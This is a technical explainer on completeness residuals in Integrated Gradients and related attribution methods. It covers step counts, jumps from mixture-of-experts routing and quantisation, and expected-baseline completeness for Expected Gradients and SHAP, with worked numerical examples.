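The weather model in *GNN-VIEW* uses the fewest steps. For the 50 targets that the model predicted worst, four steps recovered a median of 96% of the output change. The tool uses four steps by default for speed, although the error sometimes exceeded 5%, and *GNN-VIEW* suggests eight on a local machine with a graphics processor. In a case study of Hurricane Laura, four steps recovered 99.4% of the change in a temperature prediction and 98.8% for rainfall, and 64 steps recovered 99.99%. The ranking of the inputs barely changed between 4 and 64 steps. The model adds the previous value of each weather variable directly to its prediction, and this linear part probably helps explain why so few steps suffice.

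*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) measures how the number of steps affects both the sum of the attributions and how that sum is split. Its method subdivides IG attributions among the chains of neurons that connect an input to the output. On a small ReLU network that reads handwritten digits, with a black baseline, the residual was already below 1% of the output change at 8 steps. The paper also examines the 16,384 chains that pass through one neuron to the output for the digit 3. On the vast majority of images, the list of the strongest chains at 64 steps overlapped by more than 90% with the list at 512 steps.

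However, eight steps were too few to get the split right, even though the residual was small. On 179 images, the 8-step sums gave all of those chains a contribution of exactly zero. With 16 steps, this happened on 38 images, so coarse sampling must have caused most of the zeros.

A larger image classifier, the ImageNet-trained transformer ViT-B/16, needed more steps. Liu and colleagues used the average ImageNet image as the baseline. On pictures of pill bottles, the error was 1.8% of the output change at 128 steps, 0.9% at 256 and 0.2% at 512. At 512 steps it was 0.05% for mailbags but 1.1% for convertibles, so a step count that is enough for one class may not be enough for another. These are errors in class averages, where errors of opposite sign on different images can cancel, so the error on a single image may be larger.

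The highest step counts come from language models. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tried nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 100 questions from each of three reasoning datasets, and their baseline was the embedding of the end-of-text token. The residuals of Falcon, Llama and Mistral levelled off at around 500 steps. Qwen's varied more and fell more slowly, so they used 1,000 steps for it. These counts are 10 and 20 times Captum's default of 50. Adding more steps beyond them didn't reduce the residual much, but the remaining residual was not necessarily small.

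*Causal Integrated Gradients* shows the 1/m rate most clearly. On synthetic data with 100 features, the relative residual roughly halved each time the number of steps (K in the paper) doubled. At 100 steps, on datasets with 100 to 1,000 features, it was between 0.14% and 0.20%. Ordinary IG had a residual below 0.00001% on the same data, but only because the model was linear, so the only error was from rounding.

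The paper attributes the larger residual to derivatives that the causal method estimates. The method splits each feature's movement along the path into a part that the feature's causes predict and a remainder. It estimates how fast the remainder changes from the difference between neighbouring points. But for a linear model, these differences add up to exactly the right total, because each one starts where the last one ended. Going by the paper's formulas, the residual on this benchmark must come from the method's other new component, a right-hand sum over the slopes of the functions that predict features from their causes. On real gene-expression data, where the method must learn those functions, the median absolute residual was 0.068, compared with 0.003 for IG.

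### Totals that are exact by construction

Some methods avoid a residual by taking the total from the model's outputs instead of its gradients. They divide the path into steps and record the output at both ends of each step. The changes in output always add up to F(x) − F(x'), because every output in between is added once and subtracted once. These methods use the gradients only to divide each step's change among the features.

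According to *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026), IDGI, a variant of IG, multiplies each feature's slope by the distance the feature moves during a step, then divides the observed output change among the features in proportion to these products.

Rescaling attributions to match the true total makes the residual 0 even when the total is divided wrongly between the features. For F = x₁ + x₂², with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), the exact attributions are (1,1). A right-hand sum with one step gives (1,2), and the residual of −1 reveals the error. The IDGI rule scales (1,2) down to the true total of 2, which gives (0.67, 1.33). The residual is now 0, but the attribution to x₁, which was correct before scaling, is a third too low. With two steps the attributions are about (0.79, 1.21), and the residual is still 0.

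The residual of such a method can reveal a rounding problem or a wrong endpoint, but not an error in how each step's change is split among the features, because splitting it equally or at random would also leave a residual of 0. The only protection is to compare the attributions themselves at different step counts. The rule also fails for x₁² − x₂², where the products cancel and it has to divide by zero.

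IG-Lens applies the same idea to the layers of a language model, to find out where the probability of a token arises. The path runs through the hidden states, the vectors that one layer passes to the next. Each chosen layer's score is the change in probability since the previous chosen layer, so computing it takes no gradients. On a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, the totals with 4 and 64 steps agreed to within floating-point error, while a version that summed gradients was off by an amount of order 1/m when the number of steps m was small.

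The layer scores have no quadrature error either, but they could still be wrong even though the residual is zero. If a program loaded the wrong hidden state for a middle layer, two neighbouring scores would change by opposite amounts, so the total would stay the same.

In a polynomial network, a finite sum of gradients can give every attribution exactly, not just their total. *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces ReLU in a graph neural network with z + θz², where θ is learned. Each block at most doubles the degree of the polynomial, so after L blocks the output has degree at most 2^L. Along a straight path, the slope in each feature has degree at most 2^L − 1, and Gauss–Legendre quadrature with 2^(L−1) points integrates it exactly. This takes 4 gradients for three blocks and would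 take 512 for ten.

The guarantee covers logits but not probabilities, because the softmax function that converts logits to probabilities is not a polynomial. The residual is still a useful test of the code, since the total still comes from summed gradients. A residual larger than rounding error indicates a bug or a non-polynomial operation. Developers must choose this architecture before training, so the method cannot explain an existing ReLU network or transformer.

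## Residuals that more steps do not remove

Adding steps shrinks the quadrature error only if the output changes continuously along the path. If the output jumps, the gradients on either side of the jump contain no information about its size, so the attributions do not include it.

The function F = x₁ + 5·[x₂ > 0.5], where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, rises from 0 at the baseline (0,0) to 6 at the input (1,1). Its slope in x₁ is 1 everywhere, and its slope in x₂ is 0 everywhere except at x₂ = 0.5, where it does not exist. The attributions are therefore (1,0), and the residual is 5 with ten steps, a thousand steps, or the exact integral.

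Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, give the general formula. Let g(α) be the output along the path, and suppose that it is smooth except for jumps at τ₁ to τ_J. Integrating the slope over each smooth piece gives the change across that piece. Adding up the pieces gives the whole output change except the jumps:

g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g'(α) dα + Σⱼ [g(τⱼ⁺) − g(τⱼ⁻)]

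Here g(τⱼ⁻) and g(τⱼ⁺) are the outputs just before and just after jump j. Finer steps bring the attributions closer to the integral, so the residual approaches the sum of the jumps. Jumps of opposite sign cancel in that sum. For 5·[x₁ > 0.3] − 5·[x₂ > 0.6], on the same path, the attributions are (0,0) and the residual is 0, although each feature changed the output by 5.

### Where the jumps come from

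Real models break the link between gradients and output changes in several ways:

- **Expert routing.** In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores many small networks, the experts, and runs only the k with the highest scores. When an unused expert's score overtakes the lowest of these, the two swap places and the output jumps.
- **Rounding and quantisation.** A rounded value stays constant until it jumps to the next level, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.
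- **Hard token choices.** A language model that feeds its top-scoring token back into itself keeps the same token until another one overtakes it, and then everything computed from that token changes at once.
- **Tree ensembles.** A decision tree returns a constant for each region of inputs, so a sum of trees changes only by jumps and IG gives every feature zero.
- **Detached or replaced gradients.** A programmer can tell the software to treat part of a calculation as a constant, or to use a made-up slope for it. The output need not jump, but the gradients are no longer the slopes of F.

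Routing jumps can be large because a new expert enters with its full weight. Suppose k is 2 and the scores are 2, 1 and just under 1. A softmax over the two chosen experts gives the second a weight of 0.27. When the third expert overtakes the second, the output jumps by 0.27 times the difference between their outputs. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) removes such jumps by phasing in experts whose scores come within a small margin of the cut-off. Smoothing changes the model, however, and in the paper's language-modelling tests the smoothed model used an average of 2.5 experts instead of 2.

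Replaced gradients usually come from training. Since rounding has no useful slope, developers often train quantised networks with the straight-through estimator, which treats rounding as if it had a slope of 1. *StableQAT* (2026) and *PARQ* (2025) both criticise this estimator. If x goes from 0 to 2.3, its rounded value goes from 0 to 2. The true slopes give x an attribution of 0 and leave a residual of 2, while the straight-through slope gives 2.3 and a residual of −0.3. The second residual is smaller, but more steps will not remove either one.

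Other substitute slopes can give larger errors. *Resource-Efficient Speech Quality Prediction through Quantization Aware Training and Binary Activation Maps* (2024) trains a network whose units output only 0 or 1, and replaces their true slope with 1/(β|x| + 1)². The area under that curve is 2/β, so if β is 10, a unit that switches from 0 to 1 gets credit for a change of at most 0.2 instead of 1. The total therefore depends on β, which is a training setting.

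Whether detaching does harm depends on the method. RelP, the integration-free method in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, treats the divisor in a normalisation layer as a constant. Normalising a single positive number x gives x/|x|, which is always 1. At x = 2 the detached slope is ½, and ½ × 2 gives the correct output of 1. But if IG detaches the divisor on a path from 1 to 2, it integrates 1/x and gets a total attribution of about 0.69, even though the output doesn't change.

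### Residuals in a mixture-of-experts model

Nguyen tested how much routing contributes to the residual in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open mixture-of-experts language model. The model answered 60 questions from the Natural Questions Open dataset in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen used IG to attribute the logit of each generated token, with an all-zero embedding as the baseline and a right-hand sum. In one setting, the router chose experts afresh at every point on the path. In the other, the model reused the experts chosen at the real input at every point, so only their routing weights could vary.

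With routing recomputed, the median residual was 56% of the output change at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. With routing frozen, it fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. The frozen residual was smaller on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 at 200.

Nguyen concludes that expert selection is the main source of the residual. It probably isn't the only one, because jumps alone would leave a residual that approaches a fixed value as the steps get finer. A residual that doubles and then more than halves must also contain an error that depends on where the sample points fall. A steep but continuous rise can produce such an error. Suppose the jump in the first example is replaced with 5σ(1000(x₂ − 0.5)), where σ is the logistic curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With 50 steps, one sample lands exactly on the steepest point and the residual is −20. With 51 steps, the samples fall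 on either side of the rise and the residual is about 5. With 1,000 steps, it is practically zero.

The frozen residual also fell only from 37% to 17%, whereas an error proportional to 1/m would have fallen to about 9%. The steps may still have been too coarse, and the model's 16-bit arithmetic may have added rounding error.

A pilot on two other models, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B, gave similar results. The recomputed residual was large and erratic, and freezing changed it substantially but did not make it consistently low. Nguyen mentions other architectures on which the frozen residual was close to zero, but does not name them.

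Nguyen ran IG on Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion model that starts with a fully masked answer and fills in tokens over several passes. Once the answer exists, the order in which the tokens were filled in is fixed. The attribution code replays that order, so no discrete choice changes along the integration path.

| Steps | Steerling Base | Steerling Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 128% |
| 8 | 88% | 72% |
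| 32 | 47% | 74% |
| 128 | 26% | 27% |
| 256 | 18% | 21% |
| 512 | – | 24% |
| 1,024 | – | 15% |
| 2,048 | – | 13% |

The residual mostly falls as steps are added, which fits the explanation that the output jumps. But it is still 13% after 2,048 steps, so a large residual does not prove a jump.

Nguyen acknowledges that only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because OLMoE and Steerling differ in architecture, size, training data and how they generate text, and neither Steerling run converged. The experiments cover only one attribution method and short answers, and the computing budget limited the routing test to 60 questions.

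### A cleaner test

Xu and colleagues worked in 32-bit arithmetic, which makes rounding a much less likely explanation. They replaced one expert in each of two or three layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, and used derivatives to predict how much this would change the score difference between two answer tokens. Their path gradually blends each original expert's output into its replacement's. The prediction error is therefore a completeness residual for this path, apart from a second-derivative correction that vanishes as the steps get finer.

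With five steps, the error averaged 53% of the typical effect on Qwen and 34% on Gemma. On a subset of the replacements, going from five steps to twenty reduced the error only from 0.05692 to 0.05691 logits on Qwen and from 0.11515 to 0.11344 on Gemma. But when Xu and colleagues stopped later layers from switching experts, the five-step error dropped to about 0.3% of the typical effect on both models. This is what the jump formula predicts, and it is much stronger evidence than the OLMoE curves. When later layers were free to switch experts, at least one did so in 91.5% of the replacements on Qwen and 83.5% on Gemma.

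### What freezing changes

Freezing doesn't repair the attributions of the original model. It attributes a different function, one in which the routing decision is held fixed.

In the example F = x₁ + 5·[x₂ > 0.5], the bracket equals 1 at the input. Freezing it at that value gives x₁ + 5, which rises from 5 at the baseline to 6 at the input. The attributions are still (1,0), and now they sum to the output change. The residual falls from 5 to 0 because the output change shrinks from 6 to 1, but the jump of 5 in F is still not attributed to either feature.

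In a real model, too, the frozen and original versions agree at the input, where the code recorded the choice of experts, but they can disagree at the baseline. Frozen attributions show how the tokens affect the output given that choice, but leave out how the tokens led to it.

Fixing later experts changed the individual effects much more than it changed their average size. In Xu and colleagues' results, the average size with later experts fixed was still 91% of its original value on Qwen and 93% on Gemma. But the fixed and free versions of the same effect differed on Qwen by 0.058 logits on average, more than half the mean effect of 0.108, and on Gemma by about 31% of the mean. Xu and colleagues warn against reading the drop in error as the share of an effect that passes through routing.

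Explaining the choice of experts is a separate task. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) estimate how removing a feature of the model's internal state would affect whether the router selects a given expert, then have a language model describe the expert from its most influential features. On gpt-oss-20b, an expert's top 20 features fell into 11 unrelated groups on average, so it may be hard to explain briefly why a token went to one expert.

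### Giving each jump to a feature

*Generalized Integrated Gradients*, by Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), keeps the original model and attributes the jumps directly. They developed the method for lenders, who may combine tree ensembles with neural networks and have to give applicants reasons for a decision. It splits the output along the path into a continuous part and a part that changes only by jumps, then applies IG to the first and a separate rule to the second.

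If a jump occurs at a threshold on one feature, that feature gets the whole jump. In the example, x₂ gets 5, so the attributions are (1,5), which sum to 6. The rule treats the jump as the limit of a steep ramp in x₂. Ordinary IG gives the ramp's full height to x₂ however narrow the ramp is, so x₂ keeps that value as the width shrinks to zero.

When the path crosses several thresholds at the same point, the method divides the jump among the features using Shapley values. Suppose the path crosses thresholds on x₁ and x₂ together and the output goes from 0 to 5. Just beside the path, the output is 2 where only x₁ has crossed and 0 where only x₂ has. If x₁ crosses first, it adds 2 and x₂ adds 3. If x₂ crosses first, it adds 0 and x₁ adds 5. Averaging the two orders gives 3.5 to x₁ and 1.5 to x₂.

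The total is always right, but a small change in the function can greatly change how it is split between features. For 5·[x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ > 0.5] on the path from (0,0) to (1,1), each feature gets 2.5. If the second threshold is 0.51 instead, the path crosses x₁'s threshold first, with no effect on the output, so the entire 5 goes to x₂.

For tree ensembles, the crossings are easy to find exactly. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) gives an algorithm that starts at the top of each tree with the whole path. If both ends of the path fall on the same side of a split, the algorithm follows that branch. Otherwise it cuts the path at the threshold and follows both branches, each with its own piece. At every leaf it records the output, the position of the cut and the feature responsible, and then it merges the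 lists from all the trees. Where n thresholds meet at a point, there are 2ⁿ neighbouring regions to evaluate, so Ward and colleagues suggest sampling the regions when n is large.

Merrill and colleagues prove that their method is the only one that satisfies their axioms, which extend those of IG, but the proof only covers thresholds on individual features. A router boundary, where two experts tie, depends on many features at once. For such a boundary, they suggest assigning the jump along the direction perpendicular to it. One natural reading gives each feature a share proportional to how far its movement carries the path across the boundary. For 5·[3x₁ + x₂ > 2], the shares of x₁ and x₂ would be 3.75 and 1.25. This convention is reasonable, but the uniqueness proof does not support it.

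Xu and colleagues estimate the effect of expert switches from the recorded outputs of experts the router did not choose. With this estimate added, a one-step prediction had 60% to 63% less error than the five-step prediction on Qwen and 22% to 47% less on Gemma, depending on the set of questions. The estimate corrects the total but does not divide it among the input tokens, and it currently takes more computation than running the edited model.

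### Finding the cause of a stubborn residual

A user with a large residual can narrow down the cause in four steps:

1. Double the number of steps several times and record the signed residual each time. If it shrinks towards zero, the problem was quadrature error. If it settles at another value, suspect jumps or altered gradients. If it keeps moving around, the path probably has steep stretches that the samples have not resolved, or rounding is interfering.
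2. Plot the model's output at many points along the path. This needs no gradients, so it is cheap. For a mixture-of-experts model, also record which experts each layer uses at each point.
3. Zoom in on every sudden change. Across a steep rise, the difference in output vanishes as the two points move together, but across a jump it does not. Tran Huu and colleagues used this test on a small image classifier, where the gap persisted in the original model and vanished in the smoothed one. Add up the jumps, with their signs, and compare the sum with the residual. If there are no jumps, compare the computed slope at a few points with the actual change in output over a tiny step, which will expose a detached or replaced gradient.
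4. Freeze the discrete choices at their values for the input and run the attribution again, measuring the output change with the choices frozen at both ends. If the residual falls sharply, those choices were contributing to it. Report the frozen model's baseline output minus the original model's as well, because this is the part of the original output change that the frozen attributions leave out. In the example it is 5 − 0 = 5.

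## Random baselines and the expected-baseline form of completeness

When the baseline is random, the attributions can fail to sum to F(x) − F(x') even if every integral is exact and the model has no jumps, because F(x) − F(x') is the wrong total to compare them with. The examples below meet both conditions to isolate this effect.

### Why average over baselines

With a fixed baseline, IG gives no credit to a feature that equals its baseline value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a killer whale whose black parts go unhighlighted when the baseline is a black image. A baseline of another colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* that a black baseline may also give white pixels too much credit, because they are as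 far from black as possible.

Some data have no natural zero. In *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, Lelièvre and Chen (2024) explain models that take brain scans as input, and even a resting brain rarely shows zero activity.

A single random image also gives zero attribution to any pixel where it happens to match the input. Averaging over many random images helps because few pixels match in every draw. For example, the one-pixel model F = 1 − x responds to darkness, where x is 0 for black and 1 for white. For a black pixel, a black baseline gives an attribution of 0, while baselines of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give attributions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which average to 0.5.

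Averaging over baselines can also hide a feature's effect. With the same three baselines, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 gets attributions of −0.3, 0 and 0.3, which average to zero. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) reports a similar case, using Shapley values, in a model of hourly bike rentals. For a prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3, but it had the largest attribution of any feature in absolute value against more than 60% of the individual baselines.

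Besides averaging, *FRInGe* (2026) lists methods that address the problem by constructing a special set of baselines or by giving some candidates more weight than others.

### Expected Gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced Expected Gradients. Write B for the random baseline and IGᵢ(x; b) for the attribution of feature i when the baseline is b. Expected Gradients is the average

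EGᵢ(x) = E[IGᵢ(x; B)]

This contains an integral along the path inside an average over baselines. But the integral from 0 to 1 is itself an average, over a position α that is equally likely to be anywhere on the path. The two averages therefore combine into one:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − Bᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (B + α(x − B))]

Here B is a random draw from the baseline distribution, and α is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. To estimate the expectation, a program repeatedly draws a training example as B and a value of α, computes the gradient at the corresponding point on the path, and multiplies each feature's component by that feature's change from baseline to input. It then averages the products.

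Erion and colleagues wanted a formula that took little compute because they used attributions during training, for example to penalise an image model when neighbouring pixels had very different attributions. IG would need tens or hundreds of gradients per example at every training step. With the combined formula, one draw per example was enough, because the errors average out over many steps. They also compared Expected Gradients with IG on 18 benchmarks with synthetic data. Expected Gradients scored higher on 17, though often only slightly (3.731 against 3.667 on the first).

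A single draw of B and α isn't complete, because it samples only one point on the path. So from here on, "a draw" means a drawn baseline and its whole path integral.

For the running example, x₁·x₂ at (2,3), let the baseline B be (0,0) or (2,2), each with probability one half. From (2,2), x₁ does not change, so its attribution is 0. x₂ increases by 1 with a slope of 2, so its attribution is 2.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attributions | Sum |
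|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | (3, 3) | 6 |
| (2,2) | 4 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Average | 2 | (1.5, 2.5) | 4 |

### Three candidate reference values

Each draw in the table is complete against its own baseline: 6 is 6 − 0, and 2 is 6 − 4. The average, 4, matches neither difference. If someone subtracts a reference value T from F(x) and compares the result with the sum of the averaged attributions, the residual is

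F(x) − T − Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = E[F(B)] − T

because the attributions sum to F(x) − F(b) in each draw, and so to F(x) − E[F(B)] on average. Three choices of T suggest themselves:

| Reference value | In the example | Output change | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(x'), the output at one chosen baseline, here (0,0) | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| F(E[B]), the output at the average baseline, (1,1) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| E[F(B)], the average output over baselines | 2 | 4 | 0 |

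The first gap, E[F(B)] − F(x'), appears when a program switches to random baselines but still checks completeness against the fixed baseline x'. Adding integration steps does not shrink this gap. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* for baselines drawn along the path.

The second gap, E[F(B)] − F(E[B]), is easier to overlook, because an average training example sounds like a fair summary of the training data. IG from (1,1) gives (2,3), which sums to 5 instead of 4. The gap comes from the curvature of the model. It is zero for a linear model, and by Jensen's inequality it is never negative for a convex model, one that curves upwards in every direction. For a quadratic model it is exactly

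½ Σᵢⱼ ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ × Cov(Bᵢ, Bⱼ)

For other smooth models this is a good approximation if the baselines stay close to their mean. For x₁·x₂ it reduces to the covariance of B₁ and B₂, which is 2 − 1 × 1 = 1.

The reference value therefore depends on how the features vary together. If B₁ and B₂ are each 0 or 2 independently, their separate distributions and the mean baseline stay the same, but their covariance is zero. The average output drops from 2 to 1, and Expected Gradients gives (2,3). *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the same product with features that are 0 or 1. Making those features independent lowers the average output from 0.5 to 0.25. A program that shuffles each column of the training data separately before drawing baselines therefore changes the total of the attributions.

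### The axiom and its proof

An attribution method satisfies expected-baseline completeness if, for every model, input and baseline distribution for which the averages exist,

Σᵢ Aᵢ(x) = F(x) − E[F(B)]

Erion and colleagues give this version in their methods section. In their main text, they describe completeness more loosely, as attributions that sum to the output, which is true only if the average baseline output is zero.

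The proof for Expected Gradients needs two conditions. IG must be complete from almost every baseline, meaning that any exceptions have probability zero. The average must also exist for each feature:

E[|(xᵢ − Bᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (B + α(x − B))|] < ∞

This integrability condition makes the combined formula valid and ensures that each IGᵢ(x; B) has a finite average. The average of a finite sum is then the sum of the averages, whether or not the features are independent:

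Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = E[Σᵢ IGᵢ(x; B)] = E[F(x) − F(B)] = F(x) − E[F(B)]

Lelièvre and Chen write out the same steps. If the model's output jumps on some of the paths, the average of the signed jumps remains as a residual.

A ReLU network's gradient is bounded, so the integrability condition holds whenever the baseline has a finite mean, including when baselines are drawn from a finite training set. For some models, the condition can fail even when E[F(B)] is finite. One example is F = x₁² − x₂² with both baseline features equal to the same random number T, where T² has an infinite mean. F(B) is always 0, so its mean is also 0. But the attributions in each draw are x₁² − T² and T² − x₂², whose means are −∞ and +∞, so the sum of those means is undefined.

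The "almost every" in the first condition is useful for models with creases. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1,1), the path from (0,0) runs along the crease, but a baseline drawn uniformly from the unit square has zero probability of lying on it. The average output over the square is 2/3, and Expected Gradients gives each feature 1/6. These attributions sum to 1/3, which equals the output at (1,1) minus the average output, 1 − 2/3.

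If B always equals x', then E[F(B)] is F(x') and the axiom becomes ordinary completeness.

### The link to SHAP

Moving the reference value to the other side gives

F(x) = E[F(B)] + Σᵢ Aᵢ(x)

This is SHAP's local accuracy with φ₀ = E[F(B)], which Lundberg and Lee call the base value. In the running example, 6 = 2 + 1.5 + 2.5.

The SHAP variant closest to Expected Gradients is random-baseline Shapley, which Sundararajan and Najmi define as the average of the Shapley values over randomly drawn baselines. Merrick and Taly prove that this average equals the Shapley values from a single calculation in which absent features take random values from the baseline distribution. For x₁·x₂, Shapley values equal IG attributions for every baseline, so random-baseline Shapley also gives (1.5, 2.5).

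SHAP as Lundberg and Lee originally defined it draws the absent features from inputs that share the known features' values. This leaves the base value unchanged but can change how the attribution is divided among features. Merrick and Taly give the example of a hiring model that accepts every man and ignores how well applicants lift. Men make up 90% of the applicants, so the base value is 0.9, and a man who lifts well has an output of 1. Original SHAP divides the difference of 0.1 equally between sex and lifting, because all the good lifters in the data are men and lifting well therefore reveals an applicant's sex. Random-baseline Shapley draws the absent features without regard to the known ones, so it gives the whole 0.1 to sex and none to lifting, which the model ignores. Both attributions have the correct total.

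The base value is easy to get wrong. For a linear model Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ + c, Lundberg and Lee print the attributions wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]) with a base value of c. If F = 2x + 3, the mean of x is 5 and the input is 7, then the output is 17 and the attribution is 4. The base value must therefore be 13, the average output, but the printed formula gives 3. The formula is correct only if the weighted feature means sum to zero. They nearly do in a diabetes model that Sundararajan and Najmi trained, whose constant of 154.15 closely matches the average response in the data.

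Lundberg and Lee also offer a shortcut that replaces the average output with the output at the average features. They state that this assumes a linear model. In the running example, the shortcut would lower the base value from 2 to 1.

### Unequal weights and noisy inputs

The baselines need not count equally. If the weights wₖ add up to 1, the averaged attributions satisfy

Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ IGᵢ(x; bₖ) = F(x) − Σₖ wₖ F(bₖ)

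With weights of ¾ on (0,0) and ¼ on (2,2), the attributions are (2.25, 2.75). They sum to 5, which is F(x) = 6 minus the weighted baseline output of 1. If the weights sum to W instead of 1, the F(x) term becomes W × F(x), so a program that doesn't normalise the weights will produce a residual.

With equal weights of 1/M, the formula describes a sample of M baselines. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) states both forms for Gaussian noise baselines. One uses the average output over the whole distribution and the other uses the average output over the M images drawn, so the two differ by sampling error.

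Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution*, choose the weights separately for each input. For each baseline, they count how many of the pixels that IG ranks highest must be masked to halve the model's score. The fewer pixels this takes, the greater the baseline's weight. They prove the weighted formula, but the reference value changes from one input to the next.

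A constant reference value matters in Lelièvre and Chen's derivation, which divides the correlation between a model's predictions and the true values among regions of the brain. The derivation uses expected-baseline completeness to replace each prediction with the sum of its attributions and the reference value. The reference value drops out of the correlation because it is the same for every input, but it generally would not drop out with Tran and colleagues' weights.

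The input can be random as well. SmoothGrad, a method for cleaning up attribution maps, adds random noise to an image several times, explains each noisy copy and averages the results. If the method being averaged is IG, and X is the noisy input, the same proof gives

Σᵢ E[IGᵢ(X; B)] = E[F(X)] − E[F(B)]

The first term is the average output over noisy inputs, which may differ from F(x). Suppose noise moves the input (2,3) to (1,2) or (3,4) with equal probability, independently of the baseline. The outputs are 2 and 12, which average to 7, while F(2,3) = 6. With B still (0,0) or (2,2), the attributions average to (2,3) and sum to 7 − 2 = 5. Comparing this sum with F(x) − E[F(B)] = 4 would give a residual of −1.

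### The same total with a different split

Expected-baseline completeness determines only the sum of the attributions. IG from the single point (1,2) also sums to 4, since F(1,2) = 2, but the attributions are (2.5, 1.5), which reverses the order of the features. From (√2, √2), where the output is also 2, they are about (1.29, 2.71). If a model is continuous, the line between a baseline with an above-average output and one with a below-average output always contains a point whose output equals the average. A correct total therefore doesn't prove that a program averaged over baselines.

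The axiom also allows errors in individual draws if they cancel on average. Suppose a faulty program adds 1 to the attribution of x₁ when the baseline is (0,0) and subtracts 1 when it is (2,2). The attributions become (4,3) and (−1,2), which sum to 7 and 1 instead of 6 and 2, but their average is still (1.5, 2.5). Completeness in every draw therefore implies expected-baseline completeness, but the reverse does not hold.

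Determining the split requires a rule for combining baselines and a rule for attributing from each one. The first rule could be that mixing two baseline distributions mixes their attributions in the same proportions. Any distribution over finitely many baselines is a mixture of fixed baselines, so this rule and IG for fixed baselines yield Expected Gradients. Continuous distributions also need a continuity condition. The mixing rule excludes IG from (1,2), because an equal mixture of the baselines (0,0) and (2,2) must give the average of their attributions, (3,3) and (0,2).

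For a fixed baseline, Deng and colleagues propose a condition that narrows the choice of attributions. They expand the model as a polynomial in the features' changes from the baseline. A term with one feature must be attributed to that feature, and a term with several must be divided among those features only. In the running example, x₂ must get the whole change of 2 from the baseline (2,2), but the change of 6 from (0,0) comes from both features and can be split in any proportion. After averaging over the two baselines, x₁ can have any attribution from 0 to 3 if neither share is negative.

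Sundararajan and Najmi give two lists of axioms that do fix the split, up to technical conditions. Both include linearity, zero attribution for ignored features, equal treatment of symmetric features and invariance to changes of unit. They also presuppose completeness, without which a method that gives every feature zero would qualify. The last axiom decides between the two methods:

- **Proportionality** singles out IG. If the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features, the attributions must be proportional to the features' values.
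- **Demand monotonicity** singles out the Shapley value. If the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature must never lower its attribution.

For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5,1) with a zero baseline, IG gives 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. Both pairs sum to 216. Combined with the mixing rule, the first list leads to Expected Gradients and the second to random-baseline Shapley.

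Without the last axiom, more than one method is possible. Lundstrom and colleagues construct a path that doubles back yet satisfies completeness, linearity, unit invariance and zero attribution for ignored features. This path can give a negative attribution where a path on which no feature reverses direction could not. Non-decreasing positivity, the axiom they added to repair the earlier uniqueness claim, rules it out. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use that axiom to characterise averages over paths without reversals. These paths all share the same two end points, so attributions averaged over them still sum to F(x) − F(x'), unlike attributions averaged over baselines.

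For Expected Gradients to guarantee equal attributions to symmetric features with equal values, the baseline distribution must also be symmetric in those features. Sundararajan and Najmi state this condition for random-baseline Shapley, but Erion and colleagues state the Expected Gradients property without it. For F = x₁ + x₂ at (1,1), if the baseline averages 0 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second, the attributions are 1 and 0.5, even though the model is symmetric in the two features.

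## Baseline distributions that depend on the input

Expected Gradients draws its baselines from the same distribution for every input. Other methods use a distribution that depends on the input, for example by drawing baselines from the line between a fixed baseline and the input. Drawing them from this line is equivalent to weighting some points on the IG path more than others.

### Weighting points on the path

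Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah (2025), in *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification*, multiply the gradient at each position α by a weight w(α) before integrating:

PWᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ w(α) ∂F/∂xᵢ (x' + α(x − x')) dα

Ordinary IG has w = 1 everywhere. As before, let g(α) be the output along the path. By the chain rule, the weighted attributions sum to the integral of w(α)g'(α), so the residual is

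r = ∫₀¹ (1 − w(α)) g'(α) dα

This residual remains even if the integrals are exact and the output has no jumps.

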